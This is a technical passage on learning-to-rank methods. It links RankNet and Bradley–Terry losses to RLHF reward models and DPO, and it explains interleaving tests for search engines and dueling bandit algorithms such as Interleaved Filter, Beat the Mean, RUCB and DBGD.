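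If the person ranks all four, the Plackett–Luce model treats the ranking as a series of such choices. She picks the best of four, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. For the same scores, the probability of ranking them in order is 0.64 × 0.67 × 0.73, or 0.31. By 2008, search researchers had a loss function, ListMLE, based on this model.

A simpler method breaks the ranking into pairs and applies the pairwise loss to each. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out, RankNet does this with every pair in a ranking. OpenAI did the same with its contractors' rankings for InstructGPT.

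### Where the formula came from

This similarity is weak evidence that OpenAI learned the method from search, because a reward model is only a few steps from the Bradley–Terry model. In 1952 Bradley and Terry gave each item its own strength. Sun and colleagues trace the next step to Springall, who in 1973 calculated an item's score as a weighted sum of its features. The difference between two scores is then a weighted sum of the differences between their features, and the weights can be fitted by standard logistic regression. Replacing the weighted sum with a neural network gives RankNet, and using a network that reads text gives a reward model. Developers of reward models also have a practical reason to take these steps, because most answers appear in only one comparison, which is far too few to estimate a separate strength for each.

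Burges and colleagues reached RankNet's formula by a different route, taking the logistic function from a 1988 paper by Baum and Wilczek on how neural networks learn probabilities. They mention Bradley and Terry only after their derivation, and they call the assumption of underlying strengths "overly restrictive". Their example is a ranking in which A is certain to beat B and B is certain to beat C. A can be certain of winning only if B's strength is zero, but then B cannot be certain to beat C. The objection holds for target probabilities of exactly one, but RankNet's scores are finite, so the probabilities it produces always fit the Bradley–Terry model.

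Christiano and colleagues credit Bradley and Terry, whose model fully accounts for their loss without RankNet. Stiennon and colleagues write that their reward-modelling approach was developed in work on learning to rank, and they cite a textbook and two of Joachims's papers, but not RankNet. That acknowledgement cannot establish where the 2017 loss came from, because Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who worked on both papers, had already been using it for three years.

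The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also derives the standard reward-model loss from the Bradley-Terry model. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls this loss the default objective for reward models, citing Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper and two OpenAI papers.

### The parts RankNet lacks

No model is trained to maximise RankNet's scores, so a mistaken score does less harm in search than in RLHF. A page that RankNet scores too highly appears too high in some lists, but a language model can learn to write a certain kind of sentence all the time if the reward model scores it too highly.

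The penalty for drifting from the original model guards against this. Ziegler and colleagues also used it to keep their model's output varied and, when people judged only the style of a text, to keep the text coherent and on topic. *Follow the Winners* (2026) notes that standard methods of learning to rank whole lists have no such term. Ziegler and colleagues instead credit the idea to papers by Jaques and others from 2017 and 2019 on generating music and dialogue.

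### Ranking losses return in the open

RankNet treats all misordered pairs alike, even though users mostly look at the top of the list. In an example from Burges, a relevant page drops three places from the top while another climbs five places from near the bottom. The number of misordered pairs falls from 13 to 11, but the top of the list is worse. Burges, Ragno and Le soon corrected this weakness with LambdaRank, proposed in *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions*. It multiplies each pair's contribution to the gradient by the change in NDCG that would result from swapping the two pages. A later version helped Microsoft's team win Yahoo's 2010 ranking contest, which 1,055 teams entered.

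In 2024 this idea reached language models. By then many developers were using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023 that dispenses with the separate reward model. DPO gives an answer y to a prompt x the score

$$s(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where π is the model in training and π₀ its starting version, and puts this score into the pairwise logistic loss. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, showed that DPO's loss is RankNet's, that a version of a rival method called SLiC has the Ranking SVM's margin loss, and that DPO's variant for rankings is ListMLE. They then tried LambdaLoss, a descendant of LambdaRank, in place of these.

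Liu and colleagues, who worked at Google and Google DeepMind, undoubtedly borrowed from search research, since they name the search papers from which each loss comes. Two members of the team, Zhen Qin and Xuanhui Wang, had helped write RAX, the software library of ranking losses used in the experiments. Tianqi Liu and several others had previously worked on training language models from preferences. The team describes its explicit connection to learning to rank as the first of its kind. That is fair as far as matching the losses is concerned, although Stiennon and colleagues had acknowledged the field in 2020.

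For the main experiments, a language model wrote eight answers to each prompt. A larger model, trained on human preferences, compared the answers in pairs, and each answer's label was its average chance of winning. The table shows how often another language model preferred the trained model's output to a reference text.

| Loss | Reddit summaries | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| LambdaLoss | 68.3% | 47.9% |
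| Pairwise logistic (DPO) | 67.1% | 44.8% |
| Plackett–Luce (ListMLE) | 67.1% | 43.3% |
| Margin (SLiC) | 67.2% | 42.1% |
| Softmax | 58.6% | 28.9% |
| Squared error on single answers | 39.9% | 22.0% |

The margins of error are about one point, so LambdaLoss has a clear lead on dialogues but not on summaries. Human raters, however, gave it a larger lead on summaries. They chose its summaries as the best of three 40% of the time, against 19% for DPO and 16% for Plackett–Luce. On dialogues, they chose it 27% of the time, against 20% for each of the others. Liu and colleagues also trained on answers ranked by people. LambdaLoss again scored higher than DPO, 27.1% to 25.5%, but with 155 test prompts that is a difference of two or three answers.

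*LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), which Qin also co-wrote, extends the comparison with search by likening the language model to the part of a search engine that fetches candidate pages and the reward model to the part that re-sorts them. In tests on two models, losses that used a whole list of answers generally beat the pairwise loss, but the details differ from LiPO's. ListMLE, which had given Liu and colleagues no gain over pairs, was clearly the best on one model in a standard test of chatbot answers, with a win rate of 49.8% against 41.4% for the pairwise loss. The loss that Jin and colleagues call LambdaRank was the best on the other model, with 40.3% against 36.4%. As printed in the paper, however, it has no weights for position, which makes it RankNet's loss applied to every pair in the list. Some of the benefit may therefore come from using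 more pairs, however they are weighted.

Researchers have continued to borrow from search. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) uses LambdaLoss to rank answers across several languages. Others have questioned whether reward models should learn from pairs. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compared reward models trained on grades with models trained on choices between the same answers, and found that those trained on grades did much better. The comparison slightly favours grades, because the set of choices left out pairs in which the annotators could not tell the two answers apart. The usual reward-model loss does not allow for such ties, but RankNet's loss would have let the developers keep them by using a target probability of one half.

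## Interleaving as a test between two search engines

Whatever loss function developers use to train a ranker, they need to know whether its lists serve users better than the old ones. Judges' grades can help, but they are expensive, and judges have to guess what a stranger meant by a query. The usual alternative is an A/B test, in which a website shows different versions to two groups of users and compares how the groups behave. In Joachims's live test of Striver, each user instead saw a mixture of two rankings and compared them without knowing it. This method, called interleaving, turns one person's clicks into a preference between two whole rankings.

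### A team draft on two short lists

In 2008 Filip Radlinski, Madhu Kurup and Thorsten Joachims introduced a version called team-draft interleaving. It copies the way two captains pick teams, taking turns to choose the best player left.

Suppose engine A ranks four pages in the order a, b, c, d, and engine B ranks four in the order b, e, a, f. A program builds the mixed list in rounds and tosses a coin before each round to decide which engine goes first.

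| Round | Coin toss | First pick | Second pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A goes first | a, for A | b, for B |
| 2 | B goes first | e, for B | c, for A |

In the second round, A picks c because b is already in the list. The user sees a, b, e, c, with no sign of which engine supplied each page. If she clicks on b and e, B has two clicks and A has none, so B wins this search. If each engine gets one click, the search is a tie and does not count. After many searches, the engine with more wins is better, provided its lead is larger than chance would explain.

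The coin toss keeps position bias from favoring either engine. A careless user might click on the first result 40% of the time and the second 20% of the time, regardless of what they are. In a single search, this helps the engine that won the toss. But each engine wins half the tosses, so each averages (0.4 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.3 clicks per search from the first round, and the same reasoning applies to later rounds. Careless users therefore add noise to the result but no bias. The coin toss also offsets users' habit, found in Cornell's eye-tracking study, of choosing the upper of two results even after looking at both. Unlike inverse propensity weighting, interleaving doesn't require an estimate of how often people look at each position.

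Joachims's original method, now known as balanced interleaving, lacks this protection. When a user clicks once, the engine that ranked the clicked page higher wins. Suppose A ranks three pages a, b, c and B ranks them b, c, a. B ranks both b and c higher than A does, so a user who clicks one of the three pages at random gives B the win two times out of three, even though random clicks contain no information about quality. *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search* describes how Amazon's search team kept the balanced method but corrected the credit for each click with inverse propensity weights.

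### Damaged rankings on the arXiv search engine

To test whether a measure identifies the better of two rankings, researchers need to know already which one is better. For *How Does Clickthrough Data Reflect Retrieval Quality?* (2008), Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims created such rankings by degrading the hand-tuned ranking of arXiv's full-text search engine. One series of experiments compared the original with a cruder ranking that ignored which part of a record a search term appeared in, and with a third ranking that shuffled the top results of the crude one. The other series swapped two of the top five results, and then four, with results from further down. Each series used about a month of the site's searches.

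They first gave each user one ranking at a time and calculated eight absolute measures of behaviour:

- the share of searches that ended without a click
- the share of searches that users reworded
- the number of queries in a session
- the number of clicks per query
- the position of the highest click
- the average position of the clicks
- the time to the first click
- the time to the last click

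If such measures tracked quality, users would, for example, have abandoned more searches as the rankings got worse. None of the eight measures reliably put the rankings in their true order of quality. LASER's click positions had been similarly uninformative.

The researchers then interleaved the rankings in pairs, using both the balanced and team-draft methods. With a similar amount of traffic, each method identified the better ranking accurately and consistently. An A/B test compares groups of people who differ in patience and in what they want, and those differences can hide the effect of the ranking. In an interleaved list, the same person chooses between results from both rankings for the same query at the same moment.

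Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims had adapted this design from sensory analysis, the study of how people perceive things like tastes and smells. Bradley had also come to paired comparisons through sensory analysis, so the search experiments and the formula for reward models have a common origin.

In the arXiv experiment, absolute measures failed on a month of a small site's traffic, even though the differences in quality were large. This does not make them useless, and companies with far more users still rely on A/B tests for their final decisions.

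### Smaller differences and more users

Commercial search engines mostly improve in small steps, which are harder to detect than deliberate damage to a ranking. *Comparing the Sensitivity of Information Retrieval Metrics* (Radlinski and Craswell, 2010) tested team-draft interleaving on five pairs of rankers from the normal development of Microsoft's Bing. Three pairs differed by a major revision and two by a minor one. For comparison, trained judges had graded the top results for about 12,000 queries. Bing then showed mixed lists to a small share of its users until each experiment had around 200,000 searches with clicks.

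Radlinski and Craswell measured how much traffic the test needed by drawing random samples of these searches and checking how often a sample gave the right winner. About 50,000 searches were enough for 95% reliability. Judges had to grade about 5,000 queries to be as reliable on the major revisions and more than 10,000 on the minor ones. Interleaving needs so many searches because the better ranker wins by small margins, only 51.4% of the time even in the clearest experiment.

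Part of the reason is that rankers often agree about the top result. Of the users who searched for "facebook" and clicked on something, 96% chose the site's home page, which both rankers put first. A coin toss then decides which ranker gets the credit. Radlinski and Craswell found that they could ignore clicks on such shared top results without changing the average outcome. This made the effect of one minor revision, which changed the handling of rare queries, much clearer. Its overall lead was 0.6 percentage points, but on the 7.1% of searches that ended in a click that could distinguish the two rankers, it led by 6.9 points, the largest such lead in any of the five experiments.

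The click results mostly matched the judges' grades. Across the five pairs of rankers, interleaving had a 0.88 correlation with NDCG, the measure Microsoft had used for RankNet, though five pairs are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. In the one clear disagreement, users significantly preferred one ranker, while NDCG showed almost no difference and two coarser measures based on the same grades favoured the other. The experiment could not show whether the users or the judges were right.

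*Large Scale Validation and Analysis of Interleaved Search Evaluation* (Chapelle, Joachims and colleagues, 2012) brought together evidence from Microsoft, Yahoo and arXiv. According to *Taking the Counterfactual Online* (Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2020), the study found that team-draft results correlate highly with absolute measures such as the click-through rate, the number of clicks a ranking receives per search. Interleaving also gave consistent results with less traffic than A/B tests. Absolute measures therefore contain information about quality, but extracting it takes many more users.

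In ten later experiments at Amazon, interleaving was 60 times as sensitive as A/B tests. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking*, report that Airbnb's version needs about a fiftieth of the traffic an A/B test needs. Airbnb particularly needs this efficiency because its users travel only about twice a year and may search for days before they book. As in the arXiv experiment, its engineers tested a deliberately damaged ranking, in this case by moving a random listing to the top. An A/B test took weeks to show that this reduced bookings, while interleaving showed it with one day's data from a fraction of the users.

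Airbnb's version tosses the coin once per list and gives neither ranker credit for a listing that both would pick next. In 29 cases where Airbnb also ran an A/B test, the two methods agreed on which ranker was better 82% of the time. That is good enough for deciding which new rankers to A/B test, which is how Airbnb uses it, but it would be a poor basis for a final decision.

### When the wrong ranking wins

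Some of the errors come from the drafting itself. Take A's list a, b, c and B's list b, c, a again, and suppose that of 100 people who search, 60 want page c, 10 want page a and the other 30 want none of the three. Everyone looks at the first position, half look at the second and one in three look at the third. Shown alone, A's list gets 30 clicks, 10 on a and 20 on c. B's list gets about 33, with 30 on c and about 3 on a, so B is slightly better.

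In the mixed list, a and b fill the first two places in either order, and c always comes third. The coin assigns c to each engine half the time, so the engines split c's 20 clicks evenly, and B gets no extra credit for ranking c higher than A did. Page a always belongs to A and collects 7.5 clicks on average. A therefore beats B by 17.5 clicks to 10, and more traffic will only make this wrong result look more certain.

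Oosterhuis and de Rijke proved that such cases exist for team-draft interleaving and two later methods. They also simulated 1,000 comparisons between rankers, with three million searches for each method. Every interleaving method chose the wrong ranker in at least 2.2% of the comparisons, mostly where the click-through rates differed by less than 1%. A difference of that size matters commercially. The exact error rate depends on how the simulated users clicked, and nobody had compared enough rankers with real users to check it. The 2012 study covered at most six rankers on any engine, too few to reveal an error rate of about 2%.

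Zhang and colleagues consider the problem negligible in practice, because moving a listing by one place barely changes its chance of being booked. Their evidence is thin. In 30 experiments with a related method, a score that ignored shifts of up to two places correlated with A/B results at 0.66, and one that ignored only one-place shifts correlated at 0.64.

A coin toss also cannot correct for how a result looks. Searchers choose from a title and a short extract, the snippet, before reading the page, so an engine can win clicks by promoting pages with tempting snippets over more useful ones. Airbnb counts bookings, which require more commitment than clicks, but it had a related problem. One of its experimental rankers moved some listings up to serve a second goal, which made the top of the list slightly less attractive. Bookings stayed level in an A/B test, but the new ranker lost badly in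 the mixed list because users saw those listings next to more attractive ones from the old ranker and chose the more attractive ones. People may prefer one option when they see both and still be equally willing to accept either one alone.

A win for a whole ranking also does not show which page was responsible. Developers can sometimes work this out by pooling searches for the same query. In one of the Bing experiments, 27 searches for "shaun cassidy ruby and the rockits", a singer and his television series, each produced a winner. In 19 of them the deciding click was on the singer's Wikipedia page, and it always favoured the ranker that had placed the page higher. Radlinski and Craswell suggested that such findings could serve as training data for rankers. Pooling only works for queries that many people type.

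Interleaving compares only two rankers at a time. Testing every pair among ten rankers would take 45 tests, or 2.25 million searches at 50,000 per test. If a ranker that beats B also beats everything that B beats, developers can skip many of those tests. The Bing results were consistent with this assumption, and *Interleaved Online Testing in Large Scale Systems*, an Amazon paper that reports as many as 75 experiments, examined it further. Even so, each test fills part of people's search results with the choices of a worse ranker. The dueling bandits problem is to find the best ranker while limiting people's exposure to worse results.

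## The dueling bandits problem

*The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, a 2009 paper by Yue, Broder, Joachims and a fourth colleague at Cornell, set out the general problem of finding the best of several options through a series of comparisons. It gave the example of a company that installs a search engine for its internal documents. The software comes with several ranking functions, and which one works best depends on the company's documents and staff, so the engine has to find out while people are searching.

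### Options, duels and regret

The learner has K options. In each round it picks two, which may be the same option twice, and sees only which of them wins. In search, the options are ranking functions and a round is one interleaved list. Each pair has a fixed win probability:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon(a,b)$$

Here ε(a, b) is a's advantage over b. If users prefer a's results 55% of the time, the advantage is 0.05. The learner does not know any of these advantages at the start. Yue and colleagues assume that the options can be ranked from best to worst so that each one beats all those below it more than half the time. The top option is then a Condorcet winner, a term from voting theory for a candidate who beats every other candidate head to head.

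Yue's lecture slides, *The Dueling Bandits Problem*, include an example table comparing six options. Each number is the advantage of the option on the left over the option at the top.

| | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| B | | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| C | | | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| D | | | | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| E | | | | | 0.03 |

An ordinary bandit's regret is the payout it missed, but a duel has no payout. Yue and colleagues instead measure how strongly users would have preferred the best option, a*, to the two that the learner picked. If it picks a_t and b_t in round t, the strong regret after T rounds is

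$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ \varepsilon(a^*, a_t) + \varepsilon(a^*, b_t) \right]$$

The weak regret counts only the better of the two options:

$$\tilde R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \min\{ \varepsilon(a^*, a_t),\ \varepsilon(a^*, b_t) \}$$

In the example, a duel between E and F adds 0.10 + 0.11 = 0.21 to the strong regret, and a duel between B and C adds 0.07. Many later papers halve the sum, which only rescales the regret.

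A round has zero strong regret only when the learner compares the best option with itself. Neither term can be negative, and each is zero only for the best option, so a duel between A and F still adds 0.11 to the regret. This fits interleaving, where a user who gets A's results mixed with F's has a worse list than one who gets A's alone. But an option always beats itself half the time, so the learner gets no information from a duel between A and A and can avoid strong regret only in rounds where it learns nothing.

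The duel between A and F adds no weak regret, so a learner that has found A can keep testing challengers against it without adding any. Sui, Zoghi and colleagues' survey *Advancements in Dueling Bandits* describes a 2017 algorithm by Chen and Frazier whose expected weak regret stays below a fixed limit however many rounds it plays, whereas strong regret has no such limit.

The learner also cannot observe its own regret, because the regret from a duel between E and F depends on how each would do against A, which was not in that duel.

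### Two assumptions about the win probabilities

If the win probabilities could take any values, a duel between two options would say nothing about a third. Yue and colleagues rule this out with two assumptions, both about any three options where i ranks above j and j ranks above k. The first, strong stochastic transitivity, requires that

$$\varepsilon(i,k) \ge \max\{ \varepsilon(i,j),\ \varepsilon(j,k) \}$$

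An option must beat a distant inferior at least as clearly as it beats a near one. The second, the stochastic triangle inequality, limits how much more clearly:

$$\varepsilon(i,k) \le \varepsilon(i,j) + \varepsilon(j,k)$$

The six options above satisfy both. For A, B and D, for instance, the advantage of A over D is 0.06, which is greater than either 0.03 or 0.05 but less than their sum.

The Bradley–Terry model always satisfies both assumptions. The score gap between i and k is the sum of the gaps between i and j and between j and k, so i beats k at least as often as it beats j. Because the logistic curve flattens as the gap grows, i's advantage over j plus j's advantage over k is at least i's advantage over k. Yue and colleagues give Bradley–Terry as one example and a version of Thurstone's model, which uses a normal curve, as another. Their algorithm uses only the two inequalities and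 never fits either model, so it would also work on win probabilities that no set of scores could produce.

Real users do not always oblige. Two years later Yue and Joachims (2011), in *Beat the Mean Bandit*, published the advantages they had estimated by interleaving six ranking functions on arXiv's search engine:

| | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
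| B | | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| C | | | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| D | | | | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| E | | | | | 0.01 |

A beats B by 0.05 and B beats D by 0.06, so under strong transitivity A should beat D by at least 0.06, but it does so by only 0.04. Yue and Joachims write that the data satisfy the triangle inequality, but the printed numbers also violate it. A's advantage over E is 0.11, while its advantage over C and C's over E add up to only 0.06. Since these figures are estimates from clicks, some of the violations may be noise. Yue and Joachims mention that their results extend to a looser triangle inequality, in which the right-hand side is multiplied by a constant. A constant of about 2.8 would be large enough for the whole table.

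### Interleaved Filter

Yue and colleagues divide the T rounds into two phases. In the first, the learner looks for the best option, and in the second it plays the option it has found against itself. Their algorithm for the first phase, Interleaved Filter, has these steps:

1. Pick an option at random as the candidate.
2. Play the candidate against every remaining option in turn, one duel each, over and over, and record its win rate against each.
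3. After n duels with an option, draw an interval of √(log(TK²) / n) on either side of that win rate.
4. If the whole interval lies above one half, discard the option.
5. If the whole interval lies below one half, make that option the new candidate. Discard the old candidate, along with every option that has lost more than half its duels with it so far, erase the records and return to step 2.
6. Stop when only the candidate is left.

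The intervals are wide enough that the chance of ever discarding a better option in favour of a worse one is below 1/T. Such a mistake could add regret in every remaining round, but a loss proportional to T with a probability below 1/T adds at most a constant to the expected regret.

Step 5, which Yue and colleagues call pruning, drops some options on thin evidence. Suppose B has just beaten the candidate E convincingly, while D has narrowly lost to E so far. If D were really better than B, strong transitivity would require D to beat E at least as clearly as B does. D's losing record makes that very unlikely, so the learner can drop D without ever playing it against B.

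The algorithm plays all the candidate's matches side by side because a knockout tournament could lead to much more regret. Yue's slides compare such a tournament to a football one in which a team needs a three-goal lead to win and the spectators want to see good teams. Two equally bad teams could play for a very long time. With six options and a million rounds, log(TK²) is about 17.4, so settling a match takes about 17.4 / ε² duels. E has an advantage of only 0.03 over F, so a match between them would last about 19,300 duels and add about 4,060 to the regret. In Interleaved Filter, a candidate E also plays A, which should defeat it after about 1,740 duels. E's match with F would then end too, after adding about 365 to the regret.

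The regret bound follows from the same reasoning. A candidate's matches last at most about log T / ε² duels, where ε is now the best option's advantage over the candidate. Each duel adds a small multiple of ε to the regret. The triangle inequality ensures this, because an opponent much worse than the candidate loses quickly. A match therefore adds at most about log T / ε in total, since a worse candidate adds more regret per duel but is beaten in fewer duels.

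It remains to count the matches. Each new candidate is better than the last, and even in the worst case it is equally likely to be any of the better options. With 500 options, the learner then needs only about eight candidates on average to reach the best one, and the number grows with the logarithm of K. Pruning removes an option worse than the candidate at least half the time whenever a candidate falls, so such an option plays at most 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or two, matches against better candidates on average. The total number of matches is therefore proportional to K, and the expected regret, weak or strong, is

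$$E[R_T] = O\!\left( \frac{K}{\varepsilon_{12}} \log T \right)$$

where ε₁₂ is the best option's advantage over the second best, and O(…) means at most some constant times the expression. Twice as many options double the bound, and so does halving the gap at the top. Ten times as many rounds only add a fixed amount.

No algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor. To prove this, Yue and colleagues consider a case where every option beats those below it by the same small advantage ε. For each inferior option, they construct a second case that differs only in that this option is the best. A learner that does well in both cases must tell them apart, and only duels involving that option help it do so. It needs on the order of log T / ε² such duels, and each adds at least ε to the regret in the first case. Over all K − 1 inferior options, the total regret is on the order of K log T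 / ε, the same form as the upper bound.

### Dropping the assumptions

Interleaved Filter can do badly when strong transitivity fails. If each option loses most clearly to the one ranked just above it, each new candidate tends to rank only one place higher than the last. With 500 options, the learner may then go through hundreds of candidates instead of eight, and regret grows with the square of the number of options. Even when strong transitivity holds, the regret of a single run depends heavily on which candidate the learner happens to start with.

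Beat the Mean, the algorithm from Yue and Joachims's 2011 paper, relaxes strong transitivity. It needs only a number γ, at least 1, such that for the best option 1 and any j ranked above k,

$$\gamma\, \varepsilon(1,k) \ge \max\{ \varepsilon(1,j),\ \varepsilon(j,k) \}$$

The arXiv table requires a γ of 1.5, because B's advantage over D is 1.5 times A's. The paper still assumes that the options can be ordered from best to worst, but it assumes the triangle inequality only for triples that include the best option.

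Beat the Mean estimates how well each option does against the average of the field, rather than comparing options with a single candidate. In each round, the learner takes the option with the fewest recorded duels, plays it against a randomly chosen remaining option, and counts the result only toward the first option's win rate. When the highest and lowest win rates are far enough apart, the learner discards the option with the lowest, deletes every duel against it from the other options' records, and continues with the remaining options.

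The learner eliminates the option with the lowest average win rate rather than simply picking the one with the highest. The best option beats every other option, so its average can never be the lowest, even after others are removed. But its average may not be the highest, because the runner-up could lose to it narrowly and beat all the others by wider margins than the best option does.

Beat the Mean's regret is at most of the order of γ⁷ K log T / ε*, where ε* is the best option's smallest advantage over any other. At γ = 1 this matches Interleaved Filter's bound. Beat the Mean's bound holds with high probability in a single run as well as on average. In simulations with up to 500 options, both algorithms' average regret grew in proportion to K when γ was 1, but Interleaved Filter's varied far more from run to run. At γ = 1.3, Interleaved Filter's regret grew faster than K, while Beat the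 Mean's did not.

The bound grows with the seventh power of γ, so arXiv's γ of 1.5 multiplies it by 17. Someone also has to supply γ in advance. If the value is too low, the learner may discard the best option, and if it is too high, the learner explores much more than it needs to.

Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2014), in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, dropped both inequalities and the best-to-worst order as assumptions. Their algorithm, RUCB, assumes only that a Condorcet winner exists, so the other options may beat one another in a circle. RUCB also doesn't need γ or the number of rounds, T, as inputs, whereas the two earlier algorithms use T to set the width of their intervals.

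RUCB applies the upper confidence bound rule for ordinary bandits to pairs. If i has beaten j in w_ij duels and lost w_ji, its optimistic win rate at time t is

$$u_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{w_{ij} + w_{ji}} + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha \ln t}{w_{ij} + w_{ji}}}$$

where α is a constant above one half. The learner first picks a champion, an option whose optimistic win rate against every other is at least one half. If several qualify, it chooses among them at random, but gives a probability of one half to an option that was earlier the only one to qualify, as long as no optimistic rate has since ruled it out. It then picks as challenger the option with the highest optimistic win rate against the champion. The champion's rate against itself is exactly one half, so it plays itself only when every rival falls short of one half even with the bonus.

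Say A has won 60 of 100 duels with B after 1,000 rounds, and α is 0.51. B's optimistic rate is 0.40 + 0.19 = 0.59, so B is still a possible challenger. If A has won 600 of 1,000 duels after 10,000 rounds, B's optimistic rate is 0.40 + 0.07 = 0.47, and B no longer prevents A from dueling itself. The bonus rises slowly with t, so B will eventually become a possible challenger again. Because no option is ever ruled out permanently, an unlucky run of duels can't eliminate the best one.

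Zoghi and colleagues proved that RUCB's regret grows with K log T. They call this surprising, because K options have about K²/2 separate win probabilities and, without transitivity, none follows from the others. The full bound also has a K² term that does not grow with time. According to Sui and colleagues, that term is a problem when there are many options, and a later version, MergeRUCB, removes it by comparing options in small batches.

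Zoghi and colleagues tested RUCB on 64 simple rankers, each of which sorted pages by a single feature such as PageRank. They estimated each pair's win probabilities from 4,000 interleaved comparisons with simulated clicks. RUCB accumulated between a tenth and a fifth of the regret of SAVAGE, a 2013 algorithm that also assumes only that a Condorcet winner exists. Its lead over Beat the Mean was even larger.

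The same data show how much the weaker assumption matters. A set of rankers drawn from the 64 had a more than 97% chance of containing a Condorcet winner, whatever its size. The chance that the whole set had a consistent order fell rapidly as the set grew, because a single cycle destroys that order. Sets of 16, 32 and 64 rankers needed a γ of 4.85, 11.6 and 47.3, and even the smallest of these values multiplies Beat the Mean's bound by more than 60,000. However, 4,000 comparisons leave an uncertainty of nearly one percentage point in each win probability, so some of the cycles between closely matched rankers may not be real. The rankers, which use one feature each, are also much cruder than those a search company would test.

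A Condorcet winner may not exist either, so some later researchers used targets that always exist, such as the von Neumann winner. Others kept RUCB's outline but replaced its bonuses with random draws, as in double Thompson sampling.

### Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent

A ranking function with hundreds of adjustable weights has infinitely many versions, so a learner cannot play them all against one another. Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, searched this space with small random steps. Their algorithm, Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent (DBGD), keeps one current list of weights w and repeats the following for each query:

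1. Draw a random direction u of length one.
2. Make a trial ranker with the weights w + δu.
3. Interleave the results of the current and trial rankers and see which wins.
4. If the trial ranker wins, move the current weights to w + ηu. Otherwise leave them as they are.

The trial step δ is usually larger than the move η, because two nearly identical rankers would produce nearly identical lists and chance would decide the duel.

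The result of a single duel is noisy, but the average move is in the right direction. Suppose the trial ranker wins 55% of duels when the step is in direction u and 45% when it is in the opposite direction. If the learner tries each direction half the time, the average move is ½ × 0.55 − ½ × 0.45 = 0.05 times η in direction u. Over all possible directions, the average move approximately follows the gradient, the direction in which the win probability rises fastest. Yue and Joachims took this method of estimating a gradient from Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan (2005), who had used numerical losses, and showed that it also works with only wins and defeats.

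Their proof assumes that each ranker has a value v(w) that nobody observes, and that one ranker beats another with probability σ(v(w) − v(w′)). If σ is the logistic function, this is the Bradley–Terry model with the value as the score. The value must also be strictly concave, like a hill with a single peak and no flat stretches. Under these conditions the expected strong regret is at most

$$2 \lambda_T\, T^{3/4} \sqrt{26 R d L}$$

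where d is the number of weights, R the radius of the space that contains them, L a limit on how fast the win probability can change with the weights, and λ_T a factor that approaches one as T grows. Regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, but only with the fourth root of T, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many rounds. With 367 weights and R and L equal to one, it allows a regret of about 3.5 per round even after ten million searches. Since a round can never cost more than 1, the bound says nothing at that point.

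In practice DBGD did far better than this. Yue and Joachims simulated users with a Microsoft dataset that Chris Burges, of RankNet, had provided. It had 1,000 training queries with about 50 graded pages each, and 367 features per page. A simulated user preferred the ranking with the higher NDCG more often than not, with a probability of about 73% if the difference was 0.1. After ten million duels, DBGD's rankers scored between 0.589 and 0.596, depending on how many queries the algorithm used before each update. A Ranking SVM trained directly on the grades scored 0.612.

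DBGD performed almost as well as a standard method with much less information per example, since each duel showed only which of two whole lists was preferred. But the simulation used each query about 10,000 times on average, and its users all had the same tastes and always judged by the experts' grades. Yue and Joachims call the simulation a reasonable first step and advise against tuning algorithms to it.

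Testing one random direction per duel explores hundreds of dimensions slowly, and much of the later work tried to speed it up. *Efficient Exploration of Gradient Space for Online Learning to Rank* (2018) describes several attempts, including one that mixes the results of many trial rankers in a single list and another that compares w + δu with w − δu. According to *Learning from User Interactions with Rankings* (2020), every online method for learning rankings in the previous decade had extended DBGD until Oosterhuis and de Rijke introduced Pairwise Differentiable Gradient Descent (PDGD).

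PDGD compares pages instead of holding duels between rankers. As *To Model or to Intervene* (2019) explains, it infers preferences from clicks using Joachims's 2002 rule, and adds a preference for each clicked page over the first unclicked page after the clicks. PDGD then adjusts the ranker's weights to raise the scores of the preferred pages. To offset position bias, it scales each pair's contribution according to how likely the engine was to show the same list with the two pages swapped. The gradient is the sum of these contributions, and on average it moves the ranker towards users' preferences between the pages.

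Pairwise Differentiable Gradient Descent (PDGD) performs much better than Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent (DBGD). In simulations with a million searches, *Optimizing Ranking Models in an Online Setting* (2019) found that PDGD with almost random clicks did about as well as DBGD with perfect ones. DBGD's interleaving reduces all the clicks on a list to one bit, which records the winning ranker, while PDGD uses the clicks as evidence about individual pages.

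The same paper showed that DBGD's regret bound does not apply to ranking. Doubling all the weights of a linear ranker leaves every list unchanged, so the ranker's value is constant as the weights are scaled and cannot be strictly concave. Yue and Joachims had avoided such duplicate rankers in their experiment by keeping the weights at a fixed length, but these weights form the surface of a sphere, which is not the convex set their theorem requires.

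### Duels and the comparisons in RLHF

The table compares dueling bandits with RLHF, taking InstructGPT's training as the example.

| | Dueling bandits | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| What the learner or developer chooses | Two of K options, or two settings of a ranker's weights, in every round | Prompts, and several answers to each for people to rank |
| Who judges | Users, through their clicks | Paid contractors who follow instructions |
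| Does exploration cost the user anything? | Yes, users see the worse option's results | No, contractors see the bad answers, though their time costs money |
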